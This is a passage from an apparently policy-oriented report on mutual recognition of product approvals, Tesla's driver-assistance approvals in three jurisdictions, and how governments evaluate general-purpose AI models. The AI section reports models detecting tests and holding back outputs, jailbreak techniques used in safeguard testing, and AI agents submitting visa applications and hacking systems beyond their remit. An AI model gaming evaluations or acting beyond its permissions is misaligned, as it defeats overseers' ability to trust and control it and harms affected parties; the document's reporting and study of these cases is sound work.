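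In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would decertify Canadian-made aircraft and impose a 50 per cent tariff on them until Canada approved the Gulfstreams. Officials later said that aircraft already in service would not be grounded, according to domain-b's *Trump threatens aircraft tariffs and Canadian plane decertification in Gulfstream dispute*. Fortune (2026) reported that Gradek called decertification for trade reasons unprecedented. The FAA has the power to certify aircraft in the United States.

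Canada approved all four models in February. Its transport minister rejected suggestions of political pressure, while Gradek said that Canada's hesitation ended after the threat. The timing supports Gradek's account. Reynolds (2026) reported that Gulfstream still had until the end of the year to prove to the FAA that the fuel systems of the G700 and G800 work properly in icing conditions. However, EASA had certified the G800 in April 2025, the same month as the FAA, so Canada's approval was in line with those of other careful regulators.

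The dispute continued in September. After trade talks collapsed, Trump threatened to ban sales by the Canadian maker Bombardier unless it built its aircraft in the United States, according to the Associated Press's *Trump threatens Canadian jetmaker Bombardier despite its extensive U.S. footprint* (2026).

The right to withdraw protects a country from a partner whose checks have become unreliable. A government can also use it as a bargaining tool, which harms other countries too. Any regulator that relies on Canada's approval of the Gulfstreams has to wonder whether Canada approved them on evidence or under threat. The US–EU agreement partly protects against this, since a side that suspends acceptance must give written reasons and existing approvals remain valid. But either side can end the whole agreement without giving a reason.

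### Drug factories and medical devices

Gupte and colleagues recommend mutual recognition agreements for medical devices, along with shared standards and unified monitoring after sale. The EU and the United States tried mutual recognition in a 1998 agreement, which had separate parts for telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility, electrical safety, recreational boats, drug factories and medical devices.

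The device part was meant to let European certifiers check makers against American requirements and American bodies check them against European ones. It began with a three-year trial in which the two sides were to build confidence through joint work. The full arrangement never came into operation.

The drug-factory part also stalled, but the two sides revived it. A 2012 law gave the FDA clear power to rely on foreign inspections. From 2014 the agency observed audits of European inspectorates and assessed each member state separately. It recognised the first eight in November 2017 and had covered all 28 by July 2019. Each side now generally uses the other's inspection reports but can still inspect a factory itself. The FDA can send the inspectors this frees up to countries whose inspectorates it has not recognised.

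The difference between the two parts probably comes from who did the assessing. Drug inspectors work for public authorities, and the FDA had to judge 28 of those authorities. The device part depended on private certifiers that makers choose and pay. The drug inspectors also only had to decide whether a factory follows good manufacturing practice, which the two sides define in similar ways. Neither side had to accept the other's decision on whether a medicine works.

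Device regulators later succeeded with an equally narrow question. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which has run in full since 2017, an approved auditor checks a maker's quality system against the requirements of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States in a single audit. The FDA uses the report in place of its routine inspections, and Canada has required makers of all but the lowest-risk devices to take part since 2019. The auditors are again private and paid by the maker, but the five regulators jointly assess them, observe some of their audits and see the same reports, so a lenient auditor must satisfy several authorities. The EU takes part only as an observer.

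For Harrison.ai, the maker of the chest X-ray program, one such audit could replace several inspections of how it manages its software. The company would still need a 510(k) clearance to sell the program in the United States, because the audit does not establish whether the program finds collapsed lungs.

### Reliance by smaller countries

Australia, Switzerland and Britain accept foreign decisions on the devices themselves. Australia's regulator accepts evidence from the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan and Singapore, and audits some applications before it lists the device.

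A country that relies on a foreign approval can still find faults itself. DePuy's ASR hip implant had European and American approval when Australia's national joint replacement registry showed that patients needed repeat operations unusually often. DePuy withdrew the implant in Australia in December 2009, eight months before its worldwide recall. Mutual recognition assumes that partners tell each other about problems, and this matters in both directions because a small country that reviews few devices before sale can still contribute good records of what happens to patients.

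Until May 2021, Switzerland and the EU fully recognized each other's certification of medical devices. The EU then declined to update the agreement for its new device regulation because wider talks had collapsed. Switzerland unilaterally continued to accept European certificates, while Swiss makers had to appoint representatives in the EU and relabel their products. The devices had not changed, and no safety finding had prompted the EU's decision. Swiss Medtech, the industry association, put the cost of adapting at 114 million francs, plus 75 million a year. In December 2024, the two sides finished negotiating a package that would restore recognition once they ratify it. The Swiss parliament has also told its government to open the market to devices approved outside Europe, such as those authorized by the FDA.

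Britain left the EU system at the end of 2020 and planned to stop accepting the CE mark in mid-2023. Too few British certifiers were ready, and the government moved the deadline to 2028 or 2030, depending on the device. It has since proposed to accept the mark indefinitely and to add a route for devices approved in Australia, Canada or the United States.

Britain can in principle stop accepting foreign approvals whenever it likes, but doing so would leave hospitals without products. A country that stops reviewing devices loses the staff who could do it, so its right to withdraw becomes less useful each year. A relying country also has no vote on the rules it relies on. If Britain accepts a US 510(k) clearance, it accepts a comparison with an older device that may never have been sold in Britain. Relying countries can limit this risk by choosing which kinds of foreign approval to accept and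 by keeping enough reviewers to examine the riskiest products.

### Car standards across the Atlantic

In August 2025 the EU and the United States said in a joint trade statement that they intended to recognise each other's car standards. The statement gave no date or method. The American tariff on European cars fell to 15 per cent the next month. Neither side appears to have written the recognition of standards into law since.

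Mutual recognition of car standards would require the EU and the United States to accept each other's rules, and most of the assumptions behind this are in doubt. The crash comparison by Flannagan and colleagues did not settle whether the cars are equally safe, and it left out pedestrians and cyclists, the main concern of European objectors. The European Transport Safety Council and other safety groups point out that the EU tests how the front of a car injures a pedestrian and requires automatic emergency braking, lane-keeping and speed assistance on new cars. The United States has no pedestrian crash standard in force, and its rule on automatic braking takes effect in 2029 at the earliest.

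The campaigners also note that between 2010 and 2024 road deaths fell by about a third in the EU and rose in the United States. That is weak evidence about vehicle rules, because speeds, roads and the distance people drive changed too. A better argument is that conditions of use differ, since a tall pickup designed for wide American roads would share narrow European streets with far more people on foot. Some of these trucks already reach Europe through individual vehicle approval, which waives some of the usual requirements for small numbers of vehicles. Mutual recognition would remove the limit on numbers.

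Mutual recognition of car approvals can't rest only on trust in each side's assessors, because American makers certify their own cars. Europe would have only the maker's declaration and NHTSA's later checks to rely on. A maker with a European approval would still have to certify each car under current American law.

The two sides could start with parts for which the evidence is good, as the Commission did in the earlier trade talks. That would save makers less money, but no one would have to assume that two whole cars are equally safe.

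### What recognition does to trade

Recognition cuts the cost of entering a second market, so it should increase trade between the partners. Baller's 2007 World Bank study of telecommunications equipment and medical devices found that agreements to recognise a partner's testing raised the chance that a country exports to that partner and the amount it sells. Freund and Oliver of the Peterson Institute, an economic research body in Washington, estimated in 2015 that removing the transatlantic differences in car rules would raise trade in cars by at least 20 per cent. They judged the two sets of rules to be about equally strict. If that is wrong, part of the gain would come from lowering safety.

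Savings on repeated tests are easier to count. The OECD estimated in 2019 that countries' acceptance of each other's chemical tests saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. This form of recognition requires the least trust, and countries can adopt it without changing their level of protection.

Countries outside an agreement can lose sales. Suppose a hospital in country A can buy a scanner from B, where it costs €95,000 to make, or from C, where it costs €90,000. Certification in A adds €10,000 to each, so the hospital buys from C for €100,000. If A accepts certificates from B alone, B's scanner costs €95,000 and the hospital switches. The hospital saves €5,000, but C loses the sale even though it makes the scanner for less. Country A still gains, because the certification cost was waste, whereas a tariff would have brought its government revenue.

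If the agreement instead covers any product that B's certifiers have tested, wherever it was made, C's firm can certify once in B and sell in both countries. Chen and Mattoo's 2008 study of regional agreements on standards found that mutual recognition generally promoted trade, but that agreements limited to goods made in the partner countries increased trade between the partners at the expense of imports from everyone else. It also found that harmonisation could hurt outsiders, especially where it made a market's standards stricter. Poorer countries are most at risk from agreements limited to partners' goods, because they have fewer laboratories that a foreign regulator would trust and less to offer in return.

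## One driver-assistance system in the United States, South Korea and the European Union

Europe and the United States do not yet accept each other's car rules, but South Korea already accepts American ones. Tesla's driving software has gone through all three regulatory systems. It steers, brakes, changes lanes and turns at junctions along a chosen route, on city streets as well as motorways, and uses only cameras to monitor the road. Tesla calls it Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and has sold it in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving since autumn 2026. Despite the older name, it only assists the driver, who remains responsible throughout.

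### The United States: release first, investigate later

Tesla gave a test version of its driver-assistance software to selected American drivers in October 2020 and opened it to any North American buyer in November 2022. Like Waymo's software, it needed no federal approval. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because the software could exceed speed limits and cross junctions illegally. Tesla carried out the recall through a software update.

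NHTSA has since opened two investigations. The first, opened in October 2024, concerns glare, fog and airborne dust, which can blind a camera. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, and gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage before it can demand a recall. The analysis covers 3.2 million cars, according to Just Auto.

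The second investigation began in October 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In most of the incidents, cars ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. Several happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since dealt with the problem. Both investigations were still open in June 2026, according to a letter that ETSC drafted for national ministers. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported in November on three further deadly crashes in which Tesla's software was reportedly running. Some of these may have involved Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, rather than FSD.

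To turn these counts into a crash rate, NHTSA needs to know how far the cars have driven with the system on. In July 2026, nearly two years after the first investigation began, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode. The crash count is also uncertain. Tesla told the agency that limits in its own data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

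### South Korea: the factory decides

Under the trade agreement between South Korea and the United States, Korea accepts an American-built car that meets American safety standards as if it met Korean ones. The annual cap was once 25,000 cars per maker and later 50,000. In November 2025 the two governments agreed to remove the cap, and Tesla switched on its driver-assistance software in American-built cars in Korea the same month.

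The cap had hardly affected Tesla, which by then supplied Korea mainly from Shanghai. *South Korean Group Seeks Order to Halt Tesla FSD Marketing* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports company data showing that 99 per cent of the new Teslas sold in Korea in 2025 were not eligible for the software. Kwon (2026, in Korean) found that 47,458 of the 229,311 Teslas on the road in August 2026, or 20.7 per cent, were eligible. For the Model Y, the best seller, the share was under 10 per cent. Hardware and model year also affect eligibility, but China-built cars are excluded outright because they must meet Korean standards, which require the driver to intervene directly when the car changes lanes.

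The eligible cars use the software without any Korean safety test. Lee (2026) reported in *Tesla Korea's 'unverified' FSD under scrutiny* that Tesla's country manager told the National Assembly in October that the company had never requested one. The transport ministry replied that it could not block American-built cars because no international standard governed the system.

Some owners of excluded cars tried to unlock the software with devices from Europe and China. In October Seoul police referred 80 of them to prosecutors and seized 21 devices, according to IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology site citing the Yonhap news agency. Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers* reports that they face possible prison sentences or fines of up to $15,000, and that some had traded tips on hiding the activation logs. Besides breaking the rule, this evasion may keep activations out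 of the records that would reveal a fault.

On 22 October Tesla applied for special approval for the Shanghai-made cars. Two of the application's five pages described the technology in general terms, and the other three were cover pages from a Dutch approval. Korea's testing authority rejected the application on 20 November (Nam, 2026, *Korean authority rejects request for full self-driving for China-made Teslas*). The authority asked for further material, so Tesla can try again.

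A car's place of manufacture gives almost no indication of whether this software is safe. Cars from the two factories may differ in cameras, computers or software version, and any of these could matter, but the Korean rule doesn't take them into account. The factory determines which country's standards the car has to meet. For brakes or airbags, an American declaration gives Korea some assurance because it is based on an American standard. No American standard covers the driving software, so when Korea accepts the declaration, it accepts a product that no authority has examined in advance.

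The origin rule can be defended as trade policy, because without it a maker anywhere in the world could declare that its cars met American standards and skip Korea's own rules. That is a reason to limit who gets the concession, but it doesn't make a car built in Shanghai more dangerous than one built in the United States. On 4 December Tesla began sending the software to some cars in China, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

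Korea could in principle measure the software's effect on safety by comparing its two large groups of Teslas, one with the software and one without. If the 45,000 American-built cars each cover 8,000 miles a year, they drive 360 million miles in total, about the distance needed to detect a 20 per cent difference in reported injuries at American rates. But drivers use the system for only part of their journeys. If they use it for a third of the distance, a 20 per cent reduction in injuries while it is on becomes a reduction of less than 7 per cent overall, which takes about ten times as much driving to detect. The two groups also differ in their owners and models, so even ten years of data might not show whether the software reduces injuries.

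### The European Union: Article 39 and UN Regulation 171

European rules for driver assistance include UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, which covers systems that steer and control speed together while a human supervises. The car must monitor the driver's attention and escalate its warnings when attention lapses. Governments have been amending the regulation in stages to allow more. Tesla's system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and starts manoeuvres by itself on urban and rural roads. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* argues that this combination goes beyond what even the next round of amendments would allow.

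Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858, the EU's main law on vehicle approval, allows the approval of new technology that is incompatible with existing rules. The maker must explain the incompatibility, describe the technology's effects on safety and the environment, and describe the measures that keep protection at least equivalent to that of the rules, with test results to prove it. A national authority can then grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country, which other member states may recognise immediately. Meanwhile, the European Commission prepares an EU-wide decision, on which member states vote in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. If they reject it, the provisional approvals lapse after six months, according to *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026). Ford had already used Article 39 for BlueCruise, its hands-off system for motorways.

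The Dutch authority, RDW, approved Tesla's system on 10 April 2026. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of assessment, with over 1,000 test runs and 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, some of it in extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres that test cars drove in Europe with the system, and compared those cars with recent Teslas that lacked it.

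A distance of 1.8 million kilometres is too short to show how often people get hurt. At the American rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, ordinary drivers would cause fewer than one injury over that distance. The case for approval therefore had to rest on staged tests, near misses and other substitutes for injury data.

Between the approval and June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas drove about 24 million kilometres with no "relevant incidents". At the American rate, ordinary driving over that distance would produce about 11 reported injuries. Zero injuries would therefore be informative, but RDW's explanation does not define "relevant". Deaths are too rare to be informative over this distance, with fewer than 0.2 expected.

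### Recognition and the vote

Lithuania and Estonia were the first to recognise the Dutch approval, followed by Denmark and Belgium. An Estonian official told Reuters that speeding was a worry but that drivers remain responsible. Denmark's road authority also cited driver responsibility, according to Just Auto. Italy, the most populous country to join, brought the total to 12 of the EU's 27 members in November. These countries relied mainly on RDW's work. France said in September that it would run its own tests.

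Recognition also raised the question of who monitors the cars afterwards. RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. At a meeting on 1 July, a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would also analyse the data for countries that adopt its approval. According to ETSC, RDW replied that it would contact the authorities of a country where a situation arose and discuss it with them. This leaves open who would first notice a pattern with only a few cases in each of a dozen countries.

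Approval for the whole EU requires the support of at least 15 member states with at least 65 per cent of the population. Two meetings passed without a vote, and the Commission postponed the next meeting from 1 to 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). France and Germany together have about 34 per cent of the EU's population, just short of the share needed to block a decision. France's vote was therefore important, and on 4 December its transport minister announced that it would vote in favour.

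With France, 13 countries would vote for the Dutch approval if every country that has recognised it does so. Some may not, since Estonia had not decided how to vote when it recognised the approval. The Commission was still preparing its draft at the start of December, and according to a Commission letter reported by Jakobi, all parties thought further technical changes were necessary.

### The objections and RDW's replies

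The most concrete objection was that Tesla's European version let drivers set the car to exceed the posted speed limit by up to 50 per cent. In April the Swedish Transport Administration wrote to the EU committee that it should not approve the system unless Tesla removed this ability, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). Finland and Norway also raised concerns.

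In the earlier example of a pedestrian who steps out 25 metres ahead, the quicker driver just stops in time from 50 kilometres per hour. If that is the speed limit, a car with the same reaction time and braking but a speed margin of 10 per cent above the limit hits the pedestrian at about 27 kilometres per hour. With a margin of 50 per cent, it hits the pedestrian at about 64 kilometres per hour.

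Critics also objected to the name, because a buyer could take "Full Self-Driving" to mean that the car needs no supervision. RDW had tried to prevent this misunderstanding in April by stating that a car with the system is not self-driving.

The third complaint was that outsiders could not check the evidence. Six days after the approval, ETSC put nine questions to RDW in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). It asked for the evidence behind RDW's claim that the system contributes positively to road safety, and how the car detects a driver who is holding a phone. It also asked whether RDW had tested the system in other member states and how it had dealt with the American investigations. RDW replied in general terms in June, after a debate in the Dutch parliament. It said it had tested the system extensively itself and had not relied on Tesla's information alone, but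 that commercial confidentiality limited what it could publish.

RDW has stressed that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. If so, both the crashes and the billions of miles driven in America are weaker evidence about the safety of the European version. RDW also softened its own claim, calling the system safer than other driver-assistance systems in April and "at least as safe" in June.

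Confidentiality also makes the approval less useful to regulators abroad. The Korean authority complained that it had received only the cover pages of the Dutch document. A regulator that wants to use RDW's findings depends on Tesla to provide the evidence behind them.

The last objection was to Tesla's statistics. On its *Article 39* dashboard, Tesla argues that the system is at least as safe as manual driving. It sorts collisions by type of road, by period and by whether the system or a person was driving, and acknowledges limits in how far it can control for other conditions. Those other conditions could account for a large difference in crash rates. Suppose that on city streets both the system and human drivers have one crash per million kilometres in easy conditions and four in hard ones. If 90 per cent of the system's kilometres and 60 per cent of the human drivers' kilometres are in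 easy conditions, their overall rates are 1.3 and 2.2 crashes per million kilometres. The system looks about 40 per cent safer, although it is no safer than a human driver in the same conditions.

A Reuters investigation in May questioned Tesla's safety claims, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking*, and in June Senator Markey's office (2026) called Tesla's American statistics misleading and incomplete. RDW replies that it checked whether the data it used was complete and accurate, and had its own experts review Tesla's analysis. This is a real check, and more than any American authority did before release, but outsiders cannot tell whether RDW corrected for a problem like the one above.

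### Improvement or delay

In the autumn Tesla cut the speed margin from 50 to 10 per cent and made it reset to zero whenever the car starts. Drivers must now hold the wheel above 130 kilometres per hour. The car also warns inattentive drivers sooner, and the system has its new name. According to Claims Journal, Tesla changed the speed margin and driver monitoring because of pressure from France, Germany and other European countries.

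The objecting states caught a problem with the 50 per cent margin, which RDW had approved after 18 months of work. They had leverage because Tesla needed their votes. Countries that recognised the Dutch approval early gave up some of that leverage, though their drivers now have the safer version too. Sweden's transport administration wanted no margin at all, and on the figures above a 10 per cent margin still turns a near miss into a collision.

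Drivers in the remaining countries have waited about eight months, and if the system prevents crashes, the delay has led to some avoidable injuries. The evidence for that benefit is weak. ETSC points to American research that found little sign that driver assistance prevents crashes beyond what automatic emergency braking and lane-departure prevention already achieve. The harm from driving at 75 in a 50 zone is much better established. The objecting states therefore improved the product on speed, and the changes to monitoring and the name probably helped too.

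They made much less progress on evidence. The safety file is still confidential, and the statistical objection is unresolved. France has asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely on French roads and to address drivers' feedback promptly. If the French authorities published the mileage and crash counts from that monitoring, other regulators could calculate the crash rate that NHTSA was still trying to obtain from Tesla in July.

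## How governments evaluate AI models

No government certifies general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, as safe in the way that the Dutch vehicle authority certifies cars. Several governments test models, and some require developers to test their own and disclose the results. The Dutch authority spent more than 18 months assessing a Tesla system that does one job, whereas a general-purpose model writes software, answers medical questions and carries out long tasks on a computer, and its developer may replace it within months.

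### What an evaluation involves

A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Evaluators give the model a series of tasks, often with tools, and count its successes. The number of attempts they allow can change the result. A model that succeeds at a break-in 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of failing all ten of ten attempts (0.95¹⁰), so a test of ten attempts would often miss the ability. An attacker who can try 50 times has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success.

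Evaluators must also decide how to score a refusal. When a model declines a dangerous task during a test, the refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done it. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra. If a model completes 30 tasks out of 100 and refuses 20, it scores 50 per cent by OpenAI's method and 30 per cent if refusals count as failures. OpenAI's method is the more cautious, but a regulator comparing two developers' reports needs to know which method each used.

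In safeguard tests, evaluators try to defeat the protections that make a model refuse. They may disguise a request as fiction, split it into harmless-looking parts or search for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks almost any forbidden request. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But the time experts needed to unlock help with biological misuse rose from about ten minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later. A safeguard test therefore estimates how much effort an attack takes, and somebody still has to decide how much is enough. These tests can also lead directly to fixes. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that American government testers found weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's models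 that the companies later patched.

Behaviour tests examine what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. Evaluators might give it a difficult task and an opportunity to cheat, deceive its user or switch off the software that monitors it. The results are hard to trust because a model may recognise the test and change its behaviour. *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026) cites research from OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic in which models detected evaluations and held back dangerous outputs. Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to behave differently under test, but a model can learn to do so in training without anyone intending it.

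One check on a model is to read the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI reported that this check had become harder and less reliable with Astra. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI released Astra anyway, treated its underlying alignment (how far its aims match its developer's) as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept any further decline in this check.

The last step is to judge the risk. Suppose a model can help a novice make a pathogen, and an expert needs seven hours to break its safeguards. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people would try, how many of them have the skill, and which other obstacles would stop them, none of which the tests measure. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that today's evaluations often fail to predict how a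 model performs in the real world. Even evaluators with good access can disagree. METR, an American evaluation organisation, studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from medical software and other high-risk uses. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

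Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes this risk when training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations (individual additions and multiplications). The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) lists the dangers as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyberattacks and harm to fundamental rights.

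Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A signatory writes a safety framework and, by the time it releases a systemic-risk model, sends a report on that model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model closely resembles one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

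Each signatory to the Code defines its own risk levels and decides which ones it will accept. Martino Lena argues that the Code therefore leaves developers to judge how much justification is enough. She wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points where developers make such choices, so that outsiders can compare and contest them.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models for its own evaluations, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €40 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026).

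The European Commission has begun by asking AI developers for information. It made its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*) and has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It has little capacity to test models itself. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement of the EU AI Act began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside developers' laboratories.

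### The United States government

Federal testing of AI models in the US depends on developers' consent. According to Mills, the Commerce Department's testing centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and signed others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Carvao reports that it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Its tests include attempts to bypass safeguards, and the companies share data and access to their systems.

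In June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models, the most capable ones, before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). According to Mills, the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Developers can decline the review or release a model regardless of what the testers find.

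The government has been firmer about incidents. In October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form during testing. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force named after the administration's new term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), responded on 9 October. Its statement, published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), required all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. It called this "not optional" but named no penalty for companies that fail to disclose incidents.

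Companies may be tempted not to report incidents, since a report gives regulators evidence for a case against them. The task force has responded by urging agencies to limit the liability of companies that report, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news page from the software vendor Emergent.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in 2025 and has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Developers that train such models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report with each new model. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent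 danger of death or serious injury. Fines go up to $1 million per violation.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the idea as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also starts at 10²⁶ operations but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has passed a similar law.

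The weakness of this approach is that the state learns only what the law's definitions cover. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) finds that OpenAI had to report the hack in the EU, although later incidents may fall outside the rule. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply. Under that law, losing control of a model is a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone.

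Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2024. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, told Pho that the veto was a mistake. SB 53 also became weaker in the legislature after industry lobbying, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

### Britain, China, South Korea and Australia

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has tested more frontier models than most government bodies, but it has no legal power to make developers hand over a model or to stop a release. Its access to models also depends on the US government. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays a report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the institute, and withdrew the request in October. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic had not given the institute its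 Mythos 5.1 model before release.

In China, officials review a chatbot before the public can use it. Under rules from 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. The technical standard for the assessment calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. To pass, a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of the sampled questions, refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and refuse no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The Cyberspace Administration had registered 346 services by March 2025.

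South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful systems to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to report the results to the science ministry. These rules apply to systems that meet a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, use the most advanced technology and have a broad effect on people's lives. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any.

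Australia has no such law yet. According to Mills, a bill before its parliament would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation and to quickly notify the government of incidents. Support for mandatory rules grew after an OpenAI agent got into files linked to an old Medicare data portal.

The table compares these regimes on who decides, when, how much risk they allow and what evidence they require.

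| Regime | Who decides on release | When the authority is involved | Risk allowed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Developer | Report due by release; the Commission can intervene later | Developer sets and justifies its own limit | Developer's tests, outside evaluators, the Commission's own tests |
| US government | Developer | Voluntary review of up to 30 days before release; incident reports after | None stated | CAISSI's tests, if the developer agrees |
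| California | Developer | Disclosure at release; incident reports after | Law defines a catastrophe but no acceptable probability | Published framework and summaries of tests |
| New York (from 2027) | Developer | Disclosure; incident reports within 72 hours | No acceptable probability | Published safety plan |
| Britain | Developer | Voluntary tests, often before release | None stated | The institute's own tests |
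| China | Cyberspace Administration | Before public release | Numerical pass marks for answers | Company's assessment and officials' checks |
| South Korea | Developer | Reports over the system's life | No number | Developer's risk assessment |
| Australia (bill) | Developer | Incident reports | No number | Independent evaluation |

### A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains its largest model yet, using 5 × 10²⁵ operations. With 20,000 chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second, the training run takes about 29 days.

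The model passes the EU's threshold on the sixth day. The two weeks for notifying the Commission start earlier, when the company knows that the model will pass the threshold. The company can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the company bears the burden of proof. The model is at half of California's threshold, so the state does not require a framework or a report from the company.

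Suppose the company then uses another 6 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for good results. California counts that stage too, so the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations brings the model under SB 53.

| Place | At 5 × 10²⁵ | At 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| EU | All systemic-risk duties | The same |
| US government | Voluntary testing; incident reports | The same |
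| California | None of the frontier duties | Framework, model report, incident reports |
| New York, from 2027 | None | Safety plan, incident reports |
| Britain | Voluntary testing | The same |
| China, if the company offers it to the public | Assessment and registration | The same |
| South Korea | Lighter duties, such as labelling AI output | Risk assessment and reports, if it meets the other conditions |
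| Australia | None until the bill passes | None until the bill passes |

Only the duties tied to 10²⁶ operations differ between the two columns. China's registration doesn't depend on computation, so a much smaller chatbot would need it too.

### How well computation tracks danger

Lawmakers chose computation because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. But the capability that a given amount of computation produces depends on the developer's methods. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of them had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that many had used considerably fewer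 and that the operation counts include reinforcement learning.

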